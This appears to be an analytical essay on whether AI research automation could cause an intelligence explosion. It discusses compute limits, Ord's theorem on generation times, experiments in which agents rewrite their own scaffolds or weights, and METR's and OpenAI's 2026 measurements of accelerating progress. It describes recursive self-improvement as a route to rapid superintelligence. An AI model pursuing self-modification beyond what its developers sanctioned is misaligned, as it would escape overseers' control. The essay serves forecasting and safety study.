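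Cunningham and colleagues consider a much more extreme case, in which a better algorithm doesn't raise capability until the training run is large enough for it. Let *T* be training compute, *A* the quality of the algorithms and *C* capability. The usual assumption is that *C* = *A* · *T*. In the extreme case, *C* is *T* multiplied by *A* or *T*, whichever is smaller. If *T* stays at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising *A* further to 1,000 leaves capability at 100, whereas the usual equation would give 10,000. Automated researchers could therefore discover many better algorithms that nobody had enough chips to use.

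But researchers may have found algorithms that depend on scale because they were looking for them. A company that expects to have ten times as many chips next year has little reason to look for methods that work best on the chips it has now. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI working with fixed compute might look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as university researchers already do. Past dependence on scale is therefore weaker evidence against an explosion than it first appears.

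### Compute and algorithms at Anthropic

Kaplan wrote in his December post that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that were ahead of every other model at the time. Public estimates of the number of operations had usually been too high. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, added that many of the models used far fewer, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

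The figure is surprisingly low, at most five times the compute that went into GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Training compute for notable models had been growing four- to fivefold a year, and at that rate it would have risen a hundredfold or more by 2026. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the limit also includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, points out that Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of the models, so the largest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

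Kaplan's account is good evidence that better algorithms can help without larger training runs. It is weaker evidence that progress could continue on a fixed stock of chips, because the final training run uses only a small part of the compute behind a model. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic may have found its better algorithms by running far more experiments than before, and some of the smaller models may have learned from the output of larger ones. If so, compute still limits progress, but mainly by limiting experiments.

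### Erdil and Kokotajlo

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that software alone could overcome these limits soon. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a podcast discussion from late November, Erdil says an explosion would require each generation of AI to use resources far more efficiently than the last, with a fixed pool of compute and no more data except what AI itself produced. The loop would have to continue through many factors of ten before running down, and might bring ten years of progress in six months.

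Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to expect this, and gives it a 10 to 20 per cent chance over the next three years. His median date for full automation is 2040. He still expects AI to keep improving, and thinks that by the end of 2027 it will be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, co-wrote *AI 2027* and puts the chance of such an explosion by 2029 above 50 per cent. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. He concedes that today's models have serious weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, but expects automated researchers to fix these quickly once progress accelerates.

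This answer assumes part of what Erdil disputes. Automated researchers could fix the models' poor use of data only if they could find and test a better learning method with the available chips. They might manage it, but expecting research to accelerate isn't evidence that they would.

Patel, who chaired the discussion, sides with Kokotajlo on this question and gives more specific reasons in a reply to his critics. He argues that AI research has many measures of progress that a computer can check, such as pretraining loss and how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. He also suggests training an AI only on text from before 1700 and testing whether it can work out general relativity. One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that the hard part is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't cheat, and producing the data to train on.

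Patel answered with a study he had paid for, in which the Princeton student Jerry Han compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mainly because machine-learning researchers found better ways to filter text and to generate new text with AI. Patel concluded that automated researchers could do this work without experts from other fields.

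This answer is reasonable for pretraining, but much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, where companies pay specialists to design practice tasks. It also doesn't remove the need for experiments, since the only sure way to learn whether a new filter helps is to train a model on the data it keeps.

The two forecasts are closer than they sound, as Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed. Ten years of progress in six months is twenty times the normal pace. Erdil, the more sceptical of the two, gives that about the same odds as respondents to a METR survey from August 2025 gave to a much smaller speed-up. The median expert in the survey gave a 20 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster 8 per cent, that growth in effective compute would triple its pace by 2029.

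## How quickly one generation of AI can build the next

Ten years of progress in six months would probably take several generations of AI, each building the next. When GPT-4 came out in 2023, there was a simple argument against the most extreme versions of foom, in which AI becomes superintelligent within a day. A language model might design a better one in an afternoon, but someone would still have to train the new model from scratch, which takes weeks or months on thousands of chips. If a training run takes three months, at most four generations can follow one another in a year.

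The argument limits how many generations can be built, but each could still be a large improvement on the last. A single model far better than people at research could do a great deal before anyone trained its successor. The argument also fails if a model can improve without a full training run. People suggested at the time that a model might edit its own weights, work inside a better scaffold, or improve through fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that starts from the finished model.

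### Ways round retraining

Editing weights directly looked the least promising in 2023, because a model would have to understand what billions of numbers do. It now works to a small extent. Fan, He and colleagues (*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, 2026) gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, to its graded answers on mathematics problems, and to a limited number of test runs. They blocked all ordinary training, so the model had to choose every change by reasoning. It withdrew its edit in five of the first eight sessions that included a final check. The best edit took a few hours on one chip and raised the model's accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent.

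Much of this gain seems to come from the model finishing its answers rather than from better mathematics. The original model sometimes repeated one sentence until it ran out of space, and the edit made this rarer. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) reports that ordinary training can stop this repetition in a small model within minutes by changing as few as 140 weights, without adding any skill. An edit by OpenAI's Astra did improve the small model's reasoning, but only when the model had room for very long answers. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports that edits by leading models roughly match ordinary fine-tuning on simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite.

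None of this is a loop yet. Each of Fan and colleagues' sessions started from the original weights, so a later edit replaced an earlier one instead of building on it. But the ability may grow with scale, because of the three smaller models in the same family, one made no edit and the other two damaged themselves.

Fine-tuning has gone much further. In *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM*, Dearnaley gave the usual objection, that a small amount of extra training can bring out abilities a model already has or add narrow ones, but making it much smarter in general takes about as much data as pretraining. He called this a widespread observation, not a proven fact. Reinforcement learning has since weakened the objection, because o3 far outscored GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining loss. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* adds that reinforcement learning can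 already produce training data of better than human quality.

Models can also direct some of their own fine-tuning. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) taught a model to write its own training examples and choose the settings for each update, and rewarded it when the updated version did better. Fine-tuning has shortened the wait between generations but not removed it, because reinforcement learning takes time too. In early 2025 Forethought noted that the stages after pretraining were getting longer, though they were still far shorter than pretraining.

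Rewriting the scaffold is still the quickest way to improve an AI system, and agents can now rewrite their own. How much this improvement loop can achieve depends on the slower loops around it.

### What continuous equations leave out

The growth equation behind most forecasts of an intelligence explosion calculates the rate of progress at each instant from the level of AI at that same instant, so it assumes that every improvement immediately starts to produce further improvements. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that this simplification makes infinite growth look much easier than it is.

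Ord compares the loop of AI building better AI to a microphone that picks up its own speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. A continuous equation is usually good enough for steps that short, but in AI development a step may last months or years.

As a continuous equation, growth in proportion to *A*² takes the level of AI capability, *A*, from 2 to infinity in six months. Now suppose that AI improves only at the end of each turn of the loop, and that a turn takes a year:

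*A*ₙ₊₁ = *A*ₙ + *A*ₙ²

The level *A* is unchanged after six months. It then rises to 6 after one year, 42 after two, 1,806 after three and about 3.3 million after four. This growth is extremely fast, but *A* is finite at every date and would remain so no matter how steep the rule for the next step was.

Ord calls the length of one turn the generation time, a term also used in the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. It is easy to confuse with the doubling time. In the example, the generation time stays at one year, but the doubling time falls from about 7.6 months in the first year to 1.1 months in the fourth, because each turn brings more doublings than the last. Someone who tracked only the doubling time might wrongly conclude that *A* was about to become infinite.

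### Ord's theorem

Let *T*ₙ be the length of the *n*th turn and Δ*A*ₙ the improvement it brings. Ord proves that *A* grows without limit before some finite date if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

- Σ*T*ₙ is finite. The lengths of all the turns, added together, come to a finite amount of time.
- ΣΔ*A*ₙ is infinite. The improvements, added together, eventually pass every level.

The proof has three cases. If the first sum is infinite, only finitely many turns fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so *A* is still finite on that date. If the second sum is finite, *A* stays below some ceiling no matter how many turns there are. If the first sum is finite and the second is infinite, infinitely many turns finish before a single date, and *A* passes every level by then.

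Meeting one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. Suppose the first turn takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 4, and the *n*th 12/*n*. About 12,000 turns would fit into the first ten years, but the total time would still grow without limit, so *A* would not become infinite at any finite date, even if every turn multiplied it by an enormous number. If the turns shrank slightly faster, in proportion to 1/*n*^1.01, the total time would be finite, and *A* would become infinite within it even if the *n*th turn added only 1/*n*.

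The simplest way to meet the first condition is for each turn to take half as long as the one before. In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, described a case where AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and each doubling of speed halves the time to the next doubling. If the first turn takes 12 months, all the turns together take 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months. The tenth turn would end about 17 hours before the 24 months were up, and infinitely many more turns would have to fit into the remaining time.

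Now suppose that the turns shrink in the same way but can't get shorter than one month:

| Months since the start | Turns completed, always halving | Turns completed, one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 1 |
| 18 | 2 | 2 |
| 22.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 24 | infinitely many | 5 |
| 36 | | 17 |
| 48 | | 29 |

If every turn doubled *A*, then in the version with a minimum, *A* would grow a thousandfold in the first 28.5 months and about 4,000-fold a year after that. This is very fast, but it is ordinary exponential growth, so *A* would never become infinite in a finite time. It could still count as foom if only a few turns separated human level from superintelligence.

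Ord thinks the generation time very likely has a minimum of some kind, and he sketches an explosion in four phases. At first, people set the pace and growth is exponential. Automation then shortens the generation time, and growth accelerates. Once the generation time can't fall any further, growth is exponential again, but much faster than at first. Finally, AI approaches some limit and progress levels off. In this account, growth accelerates only in the second phase, and the speed of the third depends on how short the generation time can get.

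### Fast loops and slow ones

AI development contains many loops with very different generation times. Ord suggests that a generation takes seconds for designing a better scaffold, months for designing better pretraining, and decades for designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography. He expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes, because each covers only a tiny part of what makes AI good at research.

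*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a fast loop of this kind, in which a coding agent rewrote its own scaffold while the language model inside it stayed fixed. The name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues tested each change on programming problems.

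They started with one simple agent that could run commands and edit files, and repeated the following cycle 80 times:

1. A fixed program picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions. It favours agents with high scores and few descendants, but any of them can be chosen.
2. The agent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature, and writes it into its own code.
3. The program tests the new agent, first on 10 tasks and then on more if it does well. It joins the archive if it can still edit code.

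The best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a test made from real problems in open-source software. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had developed more precise editing tools and learned to attempt a task several times, using a second model to pick the best solution.

When the original agent made all the changes, progress tapered off quickly. This suggests that the improved agents were better at improving agents, which is the feedback that a sudden jump to superintelligence would require. The highest of many scores usually overstates an agent's ability a little, but the best agent from the SWE-bench run also did well on Polyglot, which that run hadn't used. It scored 28.9 per cent, about twice the original agent's score.

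However, after 80 cycles the best agent had only roughly matched the best open scaffold people had designed for SWE-bench, and still trailed the leading commercial systems. The loop was also slower than Ord's figure of seconds suggests, because every new version needed testing. One run took about two weeks, or roughly four hours per new agent.

The model inside the scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never changed. When Zhang and colleagues put the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the finished scaffold, the score rose to 59.5 per cent with no further search. In the original scaffold, the newer model scored only 19 per cent. The fast loop had therefore improved the scaffold, but further progress came from the slow loop, in which Anthropic trained a new model.

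Other systems have more freedom to change themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit their own improvement procedure, which Zhang and colleagues kept fixed. A more flexible search may find better scaffolds sooner, but it doesn't by itself make the underlying model smarter.

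### Shorter training runs

A jump that depends on better models therefore needs faster training. Eth and Davidson argue in Forethought's main paper on the software explosion that faster training is possible because companies partly choose how long a training run lasts. A company weighs the benefit of finishing early against the cost of chips and the advantages of a larger run. If progress were so fast that a model might be out of date within weeks, the company would choose much shorter runs.

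Better algorithms would make this easier. In Eth and Davidson's example, training initially takes two months, and automated researchers then make it 30 times as efficient. The company could use the whole gain to train a more capable model in another two months, or it could cut the run to about 20 days and still have a tenfold gain left for capability. If each run takes 90 per cent as long as the last, infinitely many runs fit into 20 months. If each takes 75 per cent as long, they fit into eight. Either rate would satisfy the first condition of Ord's theorem.

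Shortening each training run makes the improvement in each generation smaller. A run that is a quarter shorter does a quarter less computation on the same chips, so algorithms must become 1.33 times as efficient to produce an equally good model. Only gains beyond that make the new model better. To match the first model, algorithms would need to be 13 times as efficient as at the start by the tenth run, which would last less than five days, and about 240 times as efficient by the twentieth, which would last about six hours. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that it might be impossible to keep shortening runs and still have strong enough returns for progress to accelerate.

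Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates how much retraining would delay acceleration. In its median case, software must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole loop, the company must also halve the training time, which takes a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes only about 20 per cent longer. The effect is larger in an extreme scenario, where the company needs two doublings instead of one.

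This estimate assumes that companies have already been shortening their runs as AI took over more of the research. If full automation came suddenly, while runs still took about three months, retraining would cause a much longer delay. Forethought also modelled this case, starting with software progress about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table gives the months from full automation until the model's equations reach infinity:

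| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Forethought concludes that an intelligence explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs have shortened to a month or less before it begins. It could still finish that quickly without shorter training runs if methods that need no retraining, such as better scaffolds or more efficient inference, produced large gains.

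The times in the table are probably too short, because the model behind them has the same weakness that Ord found in other continuous equations. In this model, the company trains its AI continuously, so a better algorithm helps at once and a turn of the loop has no minimum length. Real training adjusts the weights a very large number of times, and each adjustment starts from the result of the last, so extra chips can speed it up only to some extent. Forethought notes that if companies can't divide the work among enough chips, retraining could delay an explosion by much more.

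Foom would still be possible if training runs had a minimum length. If a useful run took at least a week, companies could train about a dozen generations in three months. The need to retrain is therefore a convincing argument against a jump within a day, and a fairly strong one against a jump within a few weeks while runs take months. It is a much weaker argument against a jump that takes several months and begins after companies have learned to train quickly.

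### What a short measurement can tell

Generation times would be useful to know, and Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report them, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. But he warns that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. The two cases with a first turn of 12 months are identical for their first four turns, so someone with 22 months of perfect data could not tell which was happening.

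Rising growth rates don't settle the question either. If *A* grew by 10 per cent in the first month, 20 per cent in the second, 30 per cent in the third and so on, it would be about 310 times its original level after a year, but it would still be finite at every later date. A period of weak growth is also inconclusive, because stronger growth later could make up for it. Ord still treats strong returns as some evidence for an explosion and weak returns as some evidence against one. He would also look at how the returns are changing and how much further the generation time could fall. Near the threshold, a tiny difference in either can determine whether an explosion happens, and measurements of AI capability are far too noisy to detect that difference.

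Ord also cautions that progress can be dangerous without a sudden jump. If automation made AI research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers make in a decade. On Davidson and Houlden's rough scale, that is about enough to get from the first fully automated AI researcher to superintelligence. A year is longer than foom allows, but safety research and public debate might not speed up to match, and each new model could be so far ahead of the last that nobody would have time to learn from the mistakes of the systems in between.

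## What the acceleration measured in 2026 shows

In November 2026 two leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, let outsiders see how fast their models had been improving. Both sets of measurements showed that progress had sped up. Anthropic's figures measure what finished models can do, while OpenAI's measure only how well base models predict text, so the two accelerations could have had different causes.

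### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The team also saw measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

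METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the speedup were near 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main evidence METR could publish comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. The forum writer dprkay (2026) estimates in *dprkay's Shortform* that they now rise 29 points a year, which would put the earlier rate at about 15.

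A good part of the rise came with Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new family of models above Anthropic's Opus line. Anthropic placed it 5.8 points above the earlier trend, or about five months of progress. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about one point above that trend. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change of pace. The unreleased models don't fit that pattern, but dprkay found that a jump at Mythos combined with a smaller change of pace matches the data quite well.

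| Calculation | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from the AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| The same data with other reasonable choices of method | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| A jump at Mythos as well as a faster pace (dprkay) | 1.63 |

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

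METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. It thinks other factors also helped at the start, in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" there.

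Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. This included estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Mowshowitz reads the assessment as finding no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

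A sceptic might not dismiss the finding for that reason, but might not rely on it much either. In its favour, METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. The company also chose which evidence investors and everyone else could see.

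### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Cotra (2026) summarises its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. First, the company must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Second, the increase must plausibly come from AI doing AI research, not from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

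Anthropic's public risk report of August described a large speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2x, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2x plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97x. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

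At the start of November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this claim on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones, so the claim is partly a forecast. It shows what Anthropic's management believes but adds little to METR's measurement, which draws on the same internal data.

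### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist reported the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki wanted developers to adopt loss as a shared measure of progress so that they could agree on limits. OpenAI measured every model on the same held-out text, taken from its own codebase.

The figures look unimpressive until one knows what the models could do. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of them. Loss is an average of logarithms, as Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, so it converts back into a typical probability that the model gave to the fragment that actually came next:

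| Model or level | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

When the figures were released, Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's expectation for the range around 0.7 is therefore an informed guess.

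METR fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models. Cotra and Denain report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's newest internal model. At the new rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with almost three years at the old rate.

Scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to the size of a training run, would have predicted a slowdown. A simple version is

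*L* = *E* + *k* · *C*^(−γ)

Here *L* is the loss, *E* is the part of it that no model can remove because some text is unpredictable, and *C* is effective compute. The constants *k* and γ come from experiments. Each tenfold increase in *C* removes the same percentage of the remaining reducible loss. If the reducible loss is 0.40 and a tenfold increase removes 10 per cent of it, successive increases lower the loss by 0.040, 0.036 and 0.032. With steady growth in effective compute, the curve should flatten.

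For a curve to become seven times steeper, effective compute must therefore grow by factors of ten more than seven times as fast as before. If OpenAI's pretraining had been gaining only tenfold a year before 2026, which is a cautious assumption, it would have had to gain more than ten-million-fold a year afterwards. That is hard to believe. It is much more likely that the company's pretraining had hardly advanced for some time, and that the factor of seven is large because the starting pace was low.

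OpenAI's chart doesn't include training compute, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fall comes from larger training runs and how much from better methods or data. Raschka would like to see the same plot with compute in place of dates, which would help to settle the question.

The measurements may also be distorted. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into fragments, and Mowshowitz mentions a worry that the chart doesn't correct for this. If the new tokenizer cut the same file into 900 fragments instead of 1,000, the loss of a model that predicted the file exactly as well as before would rise from 0.91 to 1.01, because the same total would be spread over fewer fragments. The change could have hidden real progress in the flat years and made the bend look sharper than it was. It couldn't explain the steep fall of 2026 unless OpenAI changed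 the tokenizer again. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admitted it had little held-out data.

Kaplan responded on 4 December with Anthropic's own curve, which also falls over time. He called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for limits.

### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

METR also tests public models directly. In a 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were rising fast but becoming harder to measure. They used an index called MCI and METR's better-known time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time.

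Neither the MCI nor the Epoch Capabilities Index shows the break that appears in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible reason that METR suggested on 5 December. Models differ in how much they gain from producing more output. A model with a much better base might gain less from long reasoning than its predecessors, and its test scores would then rise less than expected from its loss. METR presented this as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than its usual reports.

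Time horizons are harder to measure once models can do long tasks, because they depend on how long the tasks take people, and a task that takes days is expensive to test on even one person. METR has used the average time of the people who succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with the failed attempts included, and they rose by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, so the estimated growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. But if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the doubling time could be wrong too, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

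The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Beyond thirty minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from a horizon of three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Progress through the easier range would look like acceleration even if underlying ability rose at a constant rate.

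*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, calculated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The author expected the pace to drop again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute and could no longer grow faster than everything else.

### One speed-up per laboratory

The best rival explanation for METR's finding is also based on reinforcement learning. In the forum thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist looked at each company's best models separately. The overall frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Almost all of that acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024 but a very similar one in late 2025.

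OpenAI and Anthropic each seem to have doubled their pace only once. If AI assistance had doubled the pace on top of the gain from reasoning models, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as it originally did. Nobody credits AI agents with OpenAI's doubling, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. So nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's doubling should have a different cause, when Anthropic could simply have scaled up reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did.

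This fits METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers, since a new speed-up looks smaller when the comparison already includes OpenAI's earlier one. It also fits METR's remark that factors other than AI helped in late 2025.

But METR had data that nostalgebraist lacked, including measures of Anthropic's reinforcement learning and the compute used for it. METR would probably have noticed a large scale-up, and it still attributed most of the present acceleration to AI. Both explanations could also be partly right, if reinforcement learning started the acceleration and AI sustained it. AI was certainly doing more research by then, as the rising success rates of OpenAI's agents show. Because the evidence is redacted, the choice between the explanations depends on how far one trusts METR's judgement.

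### Two years of work arriving at once

Pretraining loss doesn't include reinforcement learning, so OpenAI's bend needs another explanation. The forum writer gw thinks public information explains most of it. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. A model code-named Spud then arrived around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's plot. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described it as two years of research coming to fruition together.

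On this account, OpenAI fixed what was wrong with its large runs, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then did a series of larger runs on chips it already had. Five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra. The largest runs take three or four months by outside estimates, so a few overlapping runs would fit in that time. gw calls this account the null hypothesis and thinks METR should have included it, but doesn't insist that it is true.

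The numbers are compatible with OpenAI catching up on a backlog of missed improvements. If the model that reached 0.76 dates from the autumn of 2026, as gw supposes, OpenAI's loss has fallen by an average of about 0.04 a year since GPT-4. That is twice the rate of the flat years but only about a quarter of the rate since February. The backlog could also be very large. If algorithms normally become six times as efficient each year while training runs grow four- to fivefold, two missed years amount to a 600- to 900-fold increase in effective compute. OpenAI can't have missed all of that, but catching up on even part of it would make the loss fall much faster.

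If gw is right, this is a real example of several gains arriving at once. Better methods and larger runs both reached OpenAI's models within months because the same obstacle had delayed both. Anyone who treated the gains as independent would not have expected them to arrive together. This also didn't require any AI to improve itself. But a company can use up a backlog only once, and its progress should then return to roughly its normal pace.

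OpenAI, by contrast, writes in its post that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, similar to the one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. The loss curve records only past progress, so it isn't evidence that this will happen. But the curve can be used to test the two views, because gw's account implies that it will flatten in 2027.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted version. She starts from the assessment's conclusion and works backwards to estimate how much AI must be helping.

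Progress in capability comes partly from growing compute and partly from better algorithms. Let *s* be the share of progress that normally comes from algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate and overall progress doubles, algorithms must be improving 1 + 1/*s* times as fast as before. This is 3 times as fast if *s* is one half and 2.5 times if it is two-thirds. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.

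Developing better algorithms also takes compute for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, labour must rise 4 to 9 times to make progress 2 to 3 times faster. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. Cotra compares the effect to a researcher living through ten days for each day that passes for everyone else, which is worth far more than having ten colleagues.

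If the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments were 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double the output of research, so AI couldn't have produced a speed-up of 2.5 or 3 times. At 0.8, labour would have to rise between 8 and 14 times. If METR's finding is right, it is some evidence that experiments hold research back less than the most pessimistic estimates imply. That inference fails near the lower end of METR's range, because an overall speed-up of 1.3 times requires algorithms to improve only about 1.5 times as fast, which is possible even at an elasticity of 0.5.

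Cotra writes that the acceleration compounds if better AI speeds up research and faster research brings better AI sooner. What she calls the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz cites a less extreme forecast by Benjamin Todd, who extends Anthropic's own data on automation. In that forecast, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does almost all of it by the end of that year.

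How strongly the acceleration must compound is easy to work out. On Davidson and Houlden's rough scale, superintelligence is about ten years of normal progress beyond the first fully automated researcher. Suppose the pace is now twice the old one:

| What happens to the pace | Time for ten years' worth of progress |
|---|---|
| It stays the same | 5 years |
| It doubles after every two years' worth of progress | 23 months |
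| It doubles after every year's worth of progress | 12 months |

Reaching superintelligence within a year would require compounding as fast as in the last row, or a much shorter distance to cover. Anthropic's record doesn't show compounding that fast. Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress after October 2025, and nostalgebraist describes its scores since the break as roughly a straight line. If progress had compounded at the last row's rate from that date, the pace would have doubled twice more by the summer of 2026, to eight times the old one. Cotra could answer that AI began to help substantially only during the year, so the loop had little time to affect the scores. A handful of noisy scores can't rule that out.

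Her own argument gives another reason for caution. People join AI companies no faster than before, while the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than it did. AI therefore has to help more and more just to keep progress at twice its old pace, and only the help beyond that can speed progress up further.

### What each pattern would look like

Suppose the AECI rose 15 points a year before October 2025 and has risen 29 a year since. The possible explanations then predict different gains for the following year:

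| Pattern | Gain in the year after October 2026 |
|---|---|
| A backlog that runs out | falls back towards 15 points |
| A one-off speed-up that lasts | about 29 points |
| Steady acceleration, with the pace doubling over the year | about 42 points |
| A sudden jump to superintelligence | about 150 points, most of them within weeks or months |

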